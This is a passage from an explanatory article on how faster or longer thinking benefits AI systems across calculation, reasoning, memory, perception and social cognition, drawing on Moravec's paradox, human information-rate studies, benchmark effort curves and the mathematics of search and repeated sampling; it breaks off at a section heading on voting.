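# Which Cognitive Tasks Gain Most from Faster Thinking in AI Systems

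## What faster thinking means and how its benefit is measured

An artificial intelligence (AI) system does not have to work at the pace of a human brain. Engineers can run it on faster hardware, run many copies of it, or let it compute for longer before it answers. The question is whether the extra thinking raises ability evenly or helps some mental tasks far more than others. People usually contrast calculation, formal reasoning and memory with perception and understanding other people.

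*Superintelligence 5* (2014), Katja Grace's reading-group notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares two ways to find a fact on the internet quickly. Grace guessed that a person sped up tenfold would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once would finish only a bit sooner than one, depending on how much they vary and whether they find a clever way to complement each other. Both cases involve ten times as much thinking, but in Grace's estimate the sped-up person finishes much sooner than the group. The estimate ignores the time that web pages take to load.

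### Serial speed, parallel capacity and test-time compute

The fast searcher has more serial speed, which is how quickly a system completes steps that must follow one another. The ten searchers have more parallel capacity, which is how many lines of thought or copies a system can run at once.

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Test-time compute is the computation that a trained model uses while answering. A model can use it in sequence by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought, and the thinking budget is the amount of written reasoning that a user allows or demands. Some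 makers also offer a related control. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes an effort setting that customers can turn up for intelligence or down for faster, cheaper results.

A model can also use test-time compute in parallel. In repeated sampling, it makes many independent attempts at a problem, and a person or program selects one. Selection is easy on a checkable task, where anyone can test a proposed answer quickly and reliably. Examples include writing formal proofs and writing programs that come with tests.

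A fast system can do the work of a group by taking each member's part in turn, but a group can match a fast system only if the job splits into parts. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace adds that groups have more communication overhead and cannot produce any single piece of work as quickly. This suggests that a fast system can do whatever a comparable group can. Grace raises one counterexample, that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but partly withdraws it because one fast system could try varied approaches at different times. That reply is more convincing for approaches than for knowledge, since thinking faster does not supply a missing fact.

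Hardware has the same imbalance. According to the chip maker Cerebras (2026), adding graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, raises total output but does not automatically speed up any one response. Chips that share a model have to synchronize after every layer of the network, and past some point this adds more waiting time than the extra computing power saves. Customers can buy some serial speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price per token. Customers can also gain speed, at some loss of quality, by choosing a smaller model with fewer layers.

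Bostrom drew a related distinction between forms of superintelligence, or intellects that far exceed human ones. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves with more members or better organization. A quality superintelligence need not be faster than a human, but it can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot. In the terms of Grace's summary, the forms differ in "direct reach" because each suits different tasks, but they have the same "indirect reach" because any of them could eventually produce the others. The question of which tasks gain most from speed concerns direct reach.

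### Three benefits and the return curve

Faster thinking can produce the same answer sooner, a better answer by a fixed deadline, or an answer that nobody would otherwise have waited long enough to get.

A return curve connects these benefits by plotting performance on a task against the thinking time or computation spent on it. If *f*(*c*) is performance after *c* steps of computation, a system that takes *s* steps per second for *T* seconds performs at *f*(*sT*). A system *k* times faster performs at *f*(*ksT*) by the same deadline, or reaches the original performance in *T*/*k* seconds.

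On any task that happens wholly inside the system, the same answer arrives *k* times sooner, whatever the shape of the curve. The answer at the deadline improves only if the curve still rises between *sT* and *ksT*. A problem becomes solvable by the deadline if the curve first crosses the level that counts as a solution within that range.

These benefits can rank tasks differently. Imagine a tenfold speed-up, a deadline of one hour and three invented jobs:

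- A payroll calculation used to fill the hour. It now takes six minutes, and the answer is exactly as correct as before.
- A programming job takes half an hour of thinking and half an hour of running tests, and the score rises five points with each doubling of thought. The old result now arrives after 33 minutes, less than twice as fast. Used in full, though, the hour yields a score about 17 points higher, because ten is roughly 3.3 doublings.
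- A proof needs eight hours of unbroken reasoning. Before the speed-up there was no proof by the deadline, and now there is one after 48 minutes.

Payroll comes first on time saved, programming on improvement in an existing answer, and the proof on reach.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the same model at several effort settings and publishes the results, which can be used to draw such curves for real systems. According to the firm's *Comparison of Models*, its Intelligence Index combines nine tests covering office work, programming, science and factual knowledge. The scores below come from the firm's *Anthropic* page and, for Gemini, its *Google* page. The minutes per task, in parentheses, count only the time the model spends writing.

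| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54 (5.5) | 56 (6.5) | 62 (15.1) | 62 (24.4) | 65 (41.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 (7.6) | 43 (9.6) | 47 (13.1) | 50 (19.2) | 49 (21.8) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 (3.1) | 48 (7.0) | 52 (9.4) | 57 (16.2) | 59 (25.2) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 (2.2) | 25 (4.0) | 30 (6.5) | 35 (9.5) | 36 (14.8) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 44 (3.8) | 55 (9.1) | 60 (15.1) | 61 (23.6) | – |

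Most of these curves climb steeply and then flatten. Gemini 4 Neon gains 11 points from its first 5.3 extra minutes and one point from its last 8.5. Extra time is also a poor substitute for a better model, since Haiku 5.5 needs 14.8 minutes to reach 36 and Opus 5.5 reaches 35 in about three. The index can't show which tasks gain, because when the average is flat, scores on one test may still be rising while scores on another stopped rising much earlier.

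A return curve also has to use the same model throughout. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Because these are different models, the comparison can't be used to estimate the benefit of speed alone.

### Extra thinking as a stand-in for speed

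Experimenters can seldom make a system ten times faster, but they can easily let it think ten times longer. In theory the effect is the same, because *f*(*ksT*) does not depend on whether the factor *k* multiplies the speed *s* or the time *T*. Software teams also turn extra speed into extra time. In Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026), Hamidou Dia of Google Cloud says that if developers have a latency budget of ten seconds for a process and get it down to five, they can use the other five seconds elsewhere.

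A model benefits from more thinking time only if it has learned to use it. Around the time of GPT-4, an engineer who worked on AI chips commented under the forum essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that more serial speed was then useless, because models would go off the rails or fall into loops within minutes. That no longer holds in general, since Claude Fable 5.2 still gains at 41.8 minutes per task. But its predecessor, Fable 5.1, gains nothing from its top setting on the same tests, so a flat curve may reflect a model's training rather than the nature of the task. Finding no benefit from longer thinking in an older model is therefore weak evidence about a later one.

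Giving a model more time on ordinary hardware can also overstate the benefit of faster thinking, because tests finish and pages load during the extra time. A faster model would still have to wait for them. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times its standard speed on Cerebras hardware. According to Cerebras, the model's weights, precision and reasoning settings are unchanged, so the comparison isolates serial speed unusually well. Yet the model finished a sample of professional tasks only 5.6 times faster, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test, 6.9 times faster. Amdahl's law describes how steps that do not speed up limit the total gain. The figures come from Cerebras, which sells the hardware. It compared only successful runs or runs of matched quality, so the figures measure how much sooner the model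 reaches an equally good answer and leave out any improvement in the answer.

A shorter wait can still improve the work if people use the time saved for another round. OpenAI reports that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and that with the faster service they see this cycle shortening to allow several rounds in a working day.

On an information-limited task, errors come from missing facts, so thinking faster or longer about the same input cannot remove them. The system needs more information, which it can get by making another observation, reading another document or asking the right person.

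### Why a clock tick is not a unit of thought

Large claims about machine speed often start from a comparison of hardware components. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a passage from Bostrom's book that puts the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 firings per second and the rate of a modern processor at about 2 billion cycles per second, which is ten million times faster. Bostrom infers from the neuron's rate that whatever the brain does in under a second cannot take much more than a hundred sequential steps, so the brain must do a great many things in parallel. The comparison gives much weaker support to the claim that an AI system thinks ten million times faster than a person.

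*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why a chip's clock rate is a poor measure of an AI's thinking speed. A GPU does nothing useful in a single clock tick. Fetching data from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds on Nvidia's A100 chip, and about 100 microseconds if it is to use the chip efficiently. A large language model might need 200 such multiplications in strict sequence for each token. At 100 microseconds each, they take 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 tokens per second. Each token therefore takes about 28 million ticks of the A100's clock. The chip can serve many other requests during those 20 milliseconds, but this parallel capacity doesn't speed up any single sequence of tokens.

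Generation speeds now exceed the ceiling of 50 tokens per second. Even at 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, or more than a million cycles of a one-gigahertz clock, so the main argument still holds.

A neuron's firing is not a unit of thought either, which is a second reason to drop the comparison. The comparison is easier to defend if the clock rate is taken as a sign of what hardware could do. The engineer quoted above calculated that a chip with a separate multiplier for every connection in the network could run about a million times faster than the brain. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, it would need roughly 310,000 times the silicon of one H100 (the A100's successor). The essay's author answered that signals would take too long to cross so much silicon, and that later layers must wait for earlier ones in any case. The engineer proposed spreading the work over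 thousands of linked chips, but conceded that slower, shared hardware earns more for the same money. Clock rates may therefore hint at a distant limit, but they don't measure how fast present systems think.

The essay's author preferred to compare total arithmetic, on which the brain and an H100 are about even, and concluded that current models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. That conclusion goes too far for serial speed. In the discussion below the essay, the same author estimated that a model at 50 tokens per second writes about 20 words per second, roughly twenty times as fast as a person typing quickly. The author put the machine's advantage in multiplying 32-bit whole numbers at a factor of ten billion or more, so the size of the lead depends heavily on the task.

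### How fast current models write

A fall 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* page lists output speeds for the Claude models. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* gives the speed of one of Google's quicker models, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives that of a leading Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The word counts below assume the common rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word. The essay on clock speeds assumed fewer words per token, which would nearly halve these counts.

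| Model | Tokens per second | Words per second, roughly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 560 | OpenAI |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max effort | 232 | 170 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 204 | 150 | *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, max effort | 134 | 100 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max effort | 95 | 70 | Artificial Analysis |
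| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 60 | *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort | 71 | 50 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max effort | 69 | 50 | Artificial Analysis |

These measurements vary with server load and method. Another snapshot from Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second. Adults speak roughly two or three words per second and silently read about four. The slower models in the table therefore write about 20 times faster than people talk, and the fastest service writes more than 200 times faster.

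A model that generates text quickly can still take a long time to start its answer. At maximum effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 thinks for more than four minutes before its answer begins, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports a wait of 214 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. Developers have used much of the speed advantage for longer chains of thought, which makes sense only where more thinking still improves the results.

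### Five families of task

Calculation means carrying out a fixed procedure on numbers. Formal reasoning means deriving conclusions by explicit rules, as in a proof, a program or a line of play in chess. Memory covers holding information in mind and retrieving facts learned earlier. Perception turns light and sound into objects, places and events. Social cognition means understanding other people. It includes theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want, feel or intend.

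For each family, it matters both whether machines lead people because of speed and whether more speed would improve the machines' results. In calculation, only the first is true. Machines lead in multiplication because they are faster, but a faster chip would only return the same products sooner. In memory, the lead may have little to do with speed. Human working memory holds about four or five chunks at a time, according to an estimate in the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, and machines lead largely because they can store more. A program can also be much worse than people at a task and still gain a great deal from more speed, if its return curve is still steep.

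## The evolutionary prediction

Computers beat people at arithmetic decades before any robot could reliably pick up a block. The best-known explanation is evolutionary, and it predicts where faster thinking will give machines the biggest lead.

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that engineers can fairly easily make computers do many things that people find hard, but struggle to make them do things that infants find easy. Moravec drew on the early history of AI. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and play good checkers. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to television cameras and robot arms. Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that the programs that only reasoned performed about as well and as quickly as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to locate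 and lift a few blocks and often failed completely.

### Old skills and new ones

*The Universal Robot* explains the difference between perception and reasoning by how long natural selection has worked on each. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and in that time large parts of the brain became efficient at both. The kind of reasoning chess demands is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little chance to improve it. People underrate seeing and walking because nearly everyone does them superbly, and they overrate human reasoning because it had no rival before computers. An engineer who builds a machine from scratch has to supply all the computation each task needs, which is an enormous amount for seeing and very little for arithmetic.

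*Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) describes why brains are so bad at paperwork. Written procedures are at most about ten thousand years old and rely on older abilities. A clerk recognizes numerals much as a forager recognized berries. A forager could drop a berry with almost no loss, but a clerk who drops one digit can spoil the whole calculation. The alertness to sounds and smells that kept foragers alive now distracts the clerk, so most of the effort in a long sum goes into suppressing the rest of the brain. A few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's 17th-century calculator could add faster and more reliably because they had no other activity to suppress.

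In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec described a "landscape of human competence" in which height represents how good people are at a task. Arithmetic and rote memorization lie in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Growing computer power is a rising flood, so machines overtake people at the lowest tasks first and the highest last. Moravec thought the flood had by then reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half century.

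### Putting numbers on the brain

Moravec's favorite example of a task at which computers far outperform people was calculating pi. William Shanks published 707 digits in 1873 after several years of calculating by hand, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months, nearly two million times as many as Shanks got right. Moravec judged that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable in perception and movement.

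The estimate for perception came from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In Moravec's 1998 version, the retina processes about ten images per second, each with a million points, and at every point it detects edges or motion. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. (In 1991 Moravec had put the whole brain at a tenth of that.)

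Scaling up by size assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful work per unit of tissue as the retina does, and Moravec admitted that most of the brain remains mysterious. But a different method gives a similar answer. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimated that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, each firing between 1 and 100 times per second. If each firing does roughly one arithmetic operation, the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second.

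Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, put people's general-purpose calculating ability at less than one instruction per second. A person doing arithmetic therefore applies less than one part in 10¹⁴ of the brain's estimated power. Moravec supposed that Garry Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, based on the processing power of Deep Blue, the computer that defeated him in 1997. Edge detection uses nearly all the processing power of the relevant tissue.

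Combined with the evolutionary account, these shares give a rough forecast. A computer with the raw power of a brain and an equally good program would match people at detecting edges, but outperform them about thirtyfold in chess and by a factor of more than 10¹⁴ in arithmetic. The chess figure is not very reliable, because Moravec had no separate measurement of how well Kasparov's brain suits chess. One thirtieth is the value that makes Deep Blue's success agree with the retina estimate. The gap between edge detection and arithmetic is so wide that even large errors would not change the order.

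### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) measured how fast people act and decide, in bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They counted only choices that matter to the task, such as which key a person presses, and ignored millisecond differences in when the person presses it.

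An advanced typist copies 120 words per minute, which is ten characters per second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

Fingers might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats of memory. In Speed Cards, contestants study a shuffled deck and recall its order five minutes after first seeing it. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, so perfect recall requires taking in about 226 bits. The record holder in 2018 studied the cards for 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. Another champion memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, a person who learned without sleep for 100 years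 would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

Ten bits per second is a round figure. Rates in their survey range from about 5 bits per second in simple reaction tests to between 30 and 50 for naming objects in a picture. Even the highest of these rates is far below what the senses deliver. Each of the six million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion, and behavior uses about one in every hundred million of those bits.

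Zheng and Meister attribute much of this gap to the difference between parallel and serial processing. The "outer brain", as they call it, handles raw sensation and muscle control, doing many things at once. The retina sends a million signals side by side, and the first visual area of the cortex analyzes patches of the image in about 10,000 parallel modules. The "inner brain" combines goals, memories and a few selected sensations into decisions, one at a time. People who face two tasks at once put off the second, guests at a noisy party follow one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one.

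Nobody knows why people think only one thought at a time. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister says a thousand parallel thoughts would make the discrepancy much smaller, and calls their absence a deep mystery. A shortage of neurons is an unlikely cause. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 artificial neurons, about as many neurons as a few square millimeters of cortex contain. Zheng and Meister favor a historical explanation. The first nervous systems probably steered animals toward food, which meant following one path at a time, and human thought may have inherited this one-at-a-time design.

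The navigation account fits poorly with Moravec's. Moravec thought that reasoning is clumsy because it is new, whereas on the navigation account it is slow because it runs on something extremely old. *The evolution of human-type consciousness*, a 2025 hypothesis paper, agrees with Moravec on this point. It contrasts a parallel, nonconscious control system, which evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years, with a late and slow conscious one. The disagreement matters more for biology than for the comparison with machines, because in both accounts people have a single slow train of deliberate thought.

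A more serious worry is that the 10 bits leave out unconscious processing. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though Sauerbrei found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that all existing estimates come from people acting through a natural body and a fixed interface. The measure also does not count the work behind a choice. A chess player who picks one of thirty legal moves expresses about five bits, whether the decision took a second or half an hour.

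With that caveat, the same measure gives a sense of how far ahead machines are. At five bits per word, a language model that writes 50 words per second produces about 250 bits per second, and OpenAI's Ultrafast service, at about 560 words per second, produces about 2,800. The lead in reading is larger. Erdil notes that many language models can take in 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy. That is 25,000 bits per second, compared with 28 to 45 for a human reader. Models read faster than they write largely because they can process a document's words in parallel but have to write a reply one token at a time.

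### Specialized modules and the social brain

If evolutionarily old skills run on efficient, parallel machinery, it matters which skills count as old. Vision and movement clearly do. Understanding other people is a less obvious candidate, and the case for including it comes mainly from evolutionary psychology.

Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, treat the structure of the mind as a question for evolutionary biology. Researchers in this tradition doubt that the brain is one general problem solver. *Evolutionary psychology and the brain*, by Duchaine, Cosmides and Tooby, quotes the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, who compares believing in a general-purpose learning process to believing in a general-purpose sense organ that "solves the problem of sensing". Animals have both eyes and ears because light and sound pose different problems, and learning to navigate and learning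 a language may likewise need different mechanisms.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives the computational version of the argument. A problem in its most general form has infinitely many candidate solutions, and a system with no built-in biases has no way to narrow them down. A module (a part of the mind that specializes in one kind of information) can exploit regularities that hold only in its own domain. Psychologists have proposed modules for recognizing faces, detecting cheaters, language, number, spatial orientation and theory of mind, among others.

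Sotala gives a reason to expect strong selection on theory of mind in particular. Success in life depended heavily on cooperating with others without being exploited, so other minds may have been the most important single selection pressure on humans. People also had to infer others' beliefs and intentions, which are invisible, from very subtle cues. Moravec dated social instincts to several million years of life in the wild, which makes them much younger than vision but much older than bookkeeping.

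The social brain hypothesis, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar developed by comparing primates, holds that they evolved large brains mainly to cope with life in large groups, where each animal has to keep track of allies, rivals and the relations between them. The hypothesis remains in dispute because brain size in primates also correlates with diet. If the hypothesis is right, much of the human brain's size evolved for dealing with other people, and judging a stranger is more like vision than like long division. That would explain why Moravec placed social interaction on a peak.

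### The prediction

People work through problems deliberately one step at a time, so a machine that performs the same steps a million times faster finishes a million times sooner. Human parallelism does little to offset this advantage in deliberate reasoning, but it offsets much more in perception. A single processor that ran a million times faster than a retinal cell would only match a retina with a million such cells working at once.

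Speed should therefore give machines their largest lead over people in calculation and rote memorization, followed by formal reasoning. The lead should be smallest, or negative, in perception. Social cognition belongs near perception if people handle it with evolved modules, and nearer to formal reasoning if they work it out step by step.

This prediction ranks tasks by how far machines lead people, which reveals little about machines' return curves. A curve can be flat even where the lead is huge, as in multiplication. The prediction also assumes that the machine has a program as good as the brain's, which machines have often lacked.

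Moravec's own evidence shows that extra speed helped a great deal in vision, the area where machines trailed people most. In the thirty years of computer vision summarized in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a computer running one million instructions per second could track a white line, one ten times faster could follow complex gray patches, and one a hundred times faster could follow roads. Programs that picked parts out of a cluttered bin took about an hour at ten million instructions per second. A thousandfold speed-up cuts that hour to under four seconds, fast enough to turn a laboratory demonstration into a usable robot.

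### How well the argument has aged

Machines have since become much better at vision. Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) points out that people used to cite computer vision as a prime example of the paradox and no longer do. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013 thanks to deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns from examples. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's 1988 book on the subject, but they needed GPUs to work well. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) now describes machines' ability to interpret images and speech as near human.

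More computation therefore greatly improved perception, as Moravec expected, but much of the benefit came during training. A network that has learned to recognize cats answers after a fixed number of steps, and running those steps faster produces the same answer sooner. So the history of vision strongly suggests that perception can benefit from computing power, but it gives little reason to think that a trained system would see better if it thought for longer.

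Models also still have some of their old weakness in perception. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) examined puzzles in the style of ARC, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. Its experiments separated perceiving the grids from reasoning about them, and found that much of the gap between people and models was in perception. In one tally, 32 of 38 failures were perceptual errors. Apparent failures of reasoning were often failures to perceive the grids correctly, and perception is something a small child does without effort.

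Erdil accepts the core of Moravec's explanation but argues that an ability's age alone is not enough. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds a second condition, that natural selection must also have strongly rewarded improvement. Communicating well gives an animal little advantage if its companions communicate badly, so selection for it stayed weak until human culture began to develop rapidly. Vision and movement meet both conditions.

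Erdil also estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, far too little to specify the brain's 100 trillion connections. Evolution must therefore have shaped the brain's general layout and way of learning, while the details come from experience. This helps explain how machines caught up so quickly in some skills that evolved long ago. They learn less efficiently than brains, but engineers can give them far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime.

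Differences in ability between people offer a rough way to apply the idea. Almost everyone performs near the limit on tasks where selection has been intense, such as walking, while the best people are far better than the average where it has been weak, as in mathematical research. Erdil therefore expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, along with software engineering, before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons. Erdil calls this picture speculative and treats the spread of human ability as one signal among many. That seems right, because practice and access to training also produce large gaps.

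### The mixed case of social reasoning

Social cognition fits the scheme least well, because part of it is deliberate and develops late. In a standard test, a child predicts where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was out of the room. To answer correctly, the child has to set aside what they know and reason from the other person's false belief. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, children master the explicit version at around age four. Infants seem to pass some versions that only track their gaze, but researchers dispute whether they understand belief or use a simpler rule, such as expecting people to return to where they last saw an object.

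The evidence from infants remains weak. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* measured surprise by pupil widening and found no evidence that 18-month-olds correctly predicted what a person with a false belief would do. It found none when the belief was true either, so the method may have missed an ability the infants had.

Adults also do much that no ancestor practiced, such as planning a negotiation or working out what a colleague meant by a terse email. These tasks take time and use explicit reasoning, so a fast machine might outperform people at them even if people remained better at reading a face at a glance. The theory of modules doesn't settle which tasks favor machines. Richard Samuels's *Massively modular minds* (2000) describes a strong version in which even reasoning and belief revision depend largely on specialized mechanisms. On that view, people may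 have no general reasoning ability for machines to surpass, only modules that suit modern problems to varying degrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* describes a heated debate about the theory's ambitions and limits.

### Which tasks people chose to compare

Narayanan's main objection is that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would sample tasks of all kinds and plot how hard each one is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks will show a strong inverse relation whether or not the evolutionary explanation is true.

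The objection is equally strong against the paradox as a general law and against any neat contrast between calculation and perception. It is weaker against comparisons of single tasks, since the gap between Shanks and the computer of 1989 does not depend on which other examples anyone picked. Several of the neglected tasks that are hard for both people and computers, such as predicting stock prices, seem to be limited by the available information.

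Narayanan also disputes that reasoning is easy for machines. The programs that Moravec praised worked in closed worlds with fully specified rules, and they broke down on messier problems that require common sense. This objection counts against the popular slogan more than against Moravec, who in 1991 already listed both common sense and perception among the million-fold deficits. *The Universal Robot* gives the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

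Narayanan's alternative explanation does not depend on biology. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and get a quick, accurate verdict on each. Medical reasoning is limited by what medicine knows. If this is right, a task's evolutionary age is a rough proxy for whether its answers are easy to check and whether the facts needed to reach them are available, both of which researchers can examine directly.

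## The computational prediction

Computer scientists can often work out from a task's structure how much a faster machine would help. For example, a machine that runs a thousand times faster can do a thousand times as much in the same time on some tasks, but no more than before on others.

### Long calculations and wide searches

In a step-by-step calculation, the work grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose a program moves a simulated planet forward one day at a time and covers ten years in an hour. If it ran a thousand times faster, it would cover ten thousand years in an hour.

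In many useful procedures, the number of steps grows faster than that. If it grows as the square of the input size, a thousandfold speed-up lets the machine handle about 32 times as much input in the same time. If it grows as the cube, the machine can handle only ten times as much, because 10³ = 1,000.

Exhaustive search gains far less. A search with *b* options at each of *d* steps has to examine *b*^*d* sequences, so a thousandfold speed-up adds log 1000 / log *b* levels. With six effective choices per step, that is about 3.9 levels, whether the search previously went 10 levels deep or 30. A chess position usually offers thirty or more legal moves, but a program that skips lines it can prove irrelevant may search about as though there were six. Better judgment about which options to examine can add much more depth than a speed-up. If a program reaches ten levels with six choices per step,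 safely narrowing the six to two would let it reach nearly 26 levels at the same speed.

Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, imagine a company that designs a fictional product, the "bandersnatch", from a written specification. The company's algorithm takes about *n*³ steps for *n* words, or roughly a month for a typical specification of 15,000 words. Competitors who know only exhaustive search must check about 2^(*n*/150) designs, which would take some 10¹⁶ years at a million designs per second. A thousandfold speed-up cuts the company's time to under an hour, but the competitors still need 10¹³ years. With the faster machines, the company can handle specifications of up to 150,000 words in a month, up from 15,000, while the competitors can handle about 7,700, up from 6,200.

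### Many attempts and a reliable check

A solver can sometimes succeed without trying every possibility. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 1% and *k* = 1,000, that chance is above 99.99%.

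The solver also has to recognize the success, so the formula describes useful performance only on tasks whose answers can be checked. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are close together. A model writes a version that compares only neighboring numbers. A test with the list 1, 5, 1.2 exposes the mistake immediately, and the model can try again.

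Extra attempts help most on problems of intermediate difficulty. If a single attempt has a one in two chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time, and another 990 add almost nothing. If the chance is one in a million, a thousand attempts raise it to only about one in a thousand.

A real workload contains problems of every difficulty, and repeated attempts tend to solve the easy ones first. Meir and colleagues show that if the distribution of problems with a very small *p* follows a power law, with density proportional to *p*^(α−1), the share of problems still unsolved after *k* attempts at each falls as *k*^(−α). A thousand times as many attempts shrink that share about 32-fold at α = 0.5, but only about eightfold at α = 0.3. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found smooth curves of roughly this kind for language models, and according to Meir and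 colleagues, α is usually below one.

The order of attempts also matters. A solver that stays with each problem until it succeeds can spend its whole budget on one that is nearly impossible. With this approach, at α = 0.5, a thousand times as many attempts solve only about 32 times as many problems. Meir and colleagues prove that an optimal schedule for independent attempts is to try each unsolved problem once, discard the solved ones, and repeat. With a very large pool of problems, the number solved under this schedule grows in proportion to the budget, so a solver that is a thousand times faster solves a thousand times as many.

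Extra attempts help less when the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a fraction *e* of the wrong ones, and the solver stops at the first acceptance. The accepted answer is then right with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*), which does not depend on the number of attempts, *k*. If *p* and *e* are both 1%, this probability is about 50%. A thousand attempts make it almost certain that the checker accepts an answer, but that answer is wrong about half the time.

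Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, concluded that with such a checker, no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten. This makes sense because later attempts go mostly to the hardest problems, where *p* is small and an accepted answer is least trustworthy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong answers pass a fixed check more often, and recommends remeasuring the checker's error rate, *e*, whenever the model changes.

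### Voting without a checker

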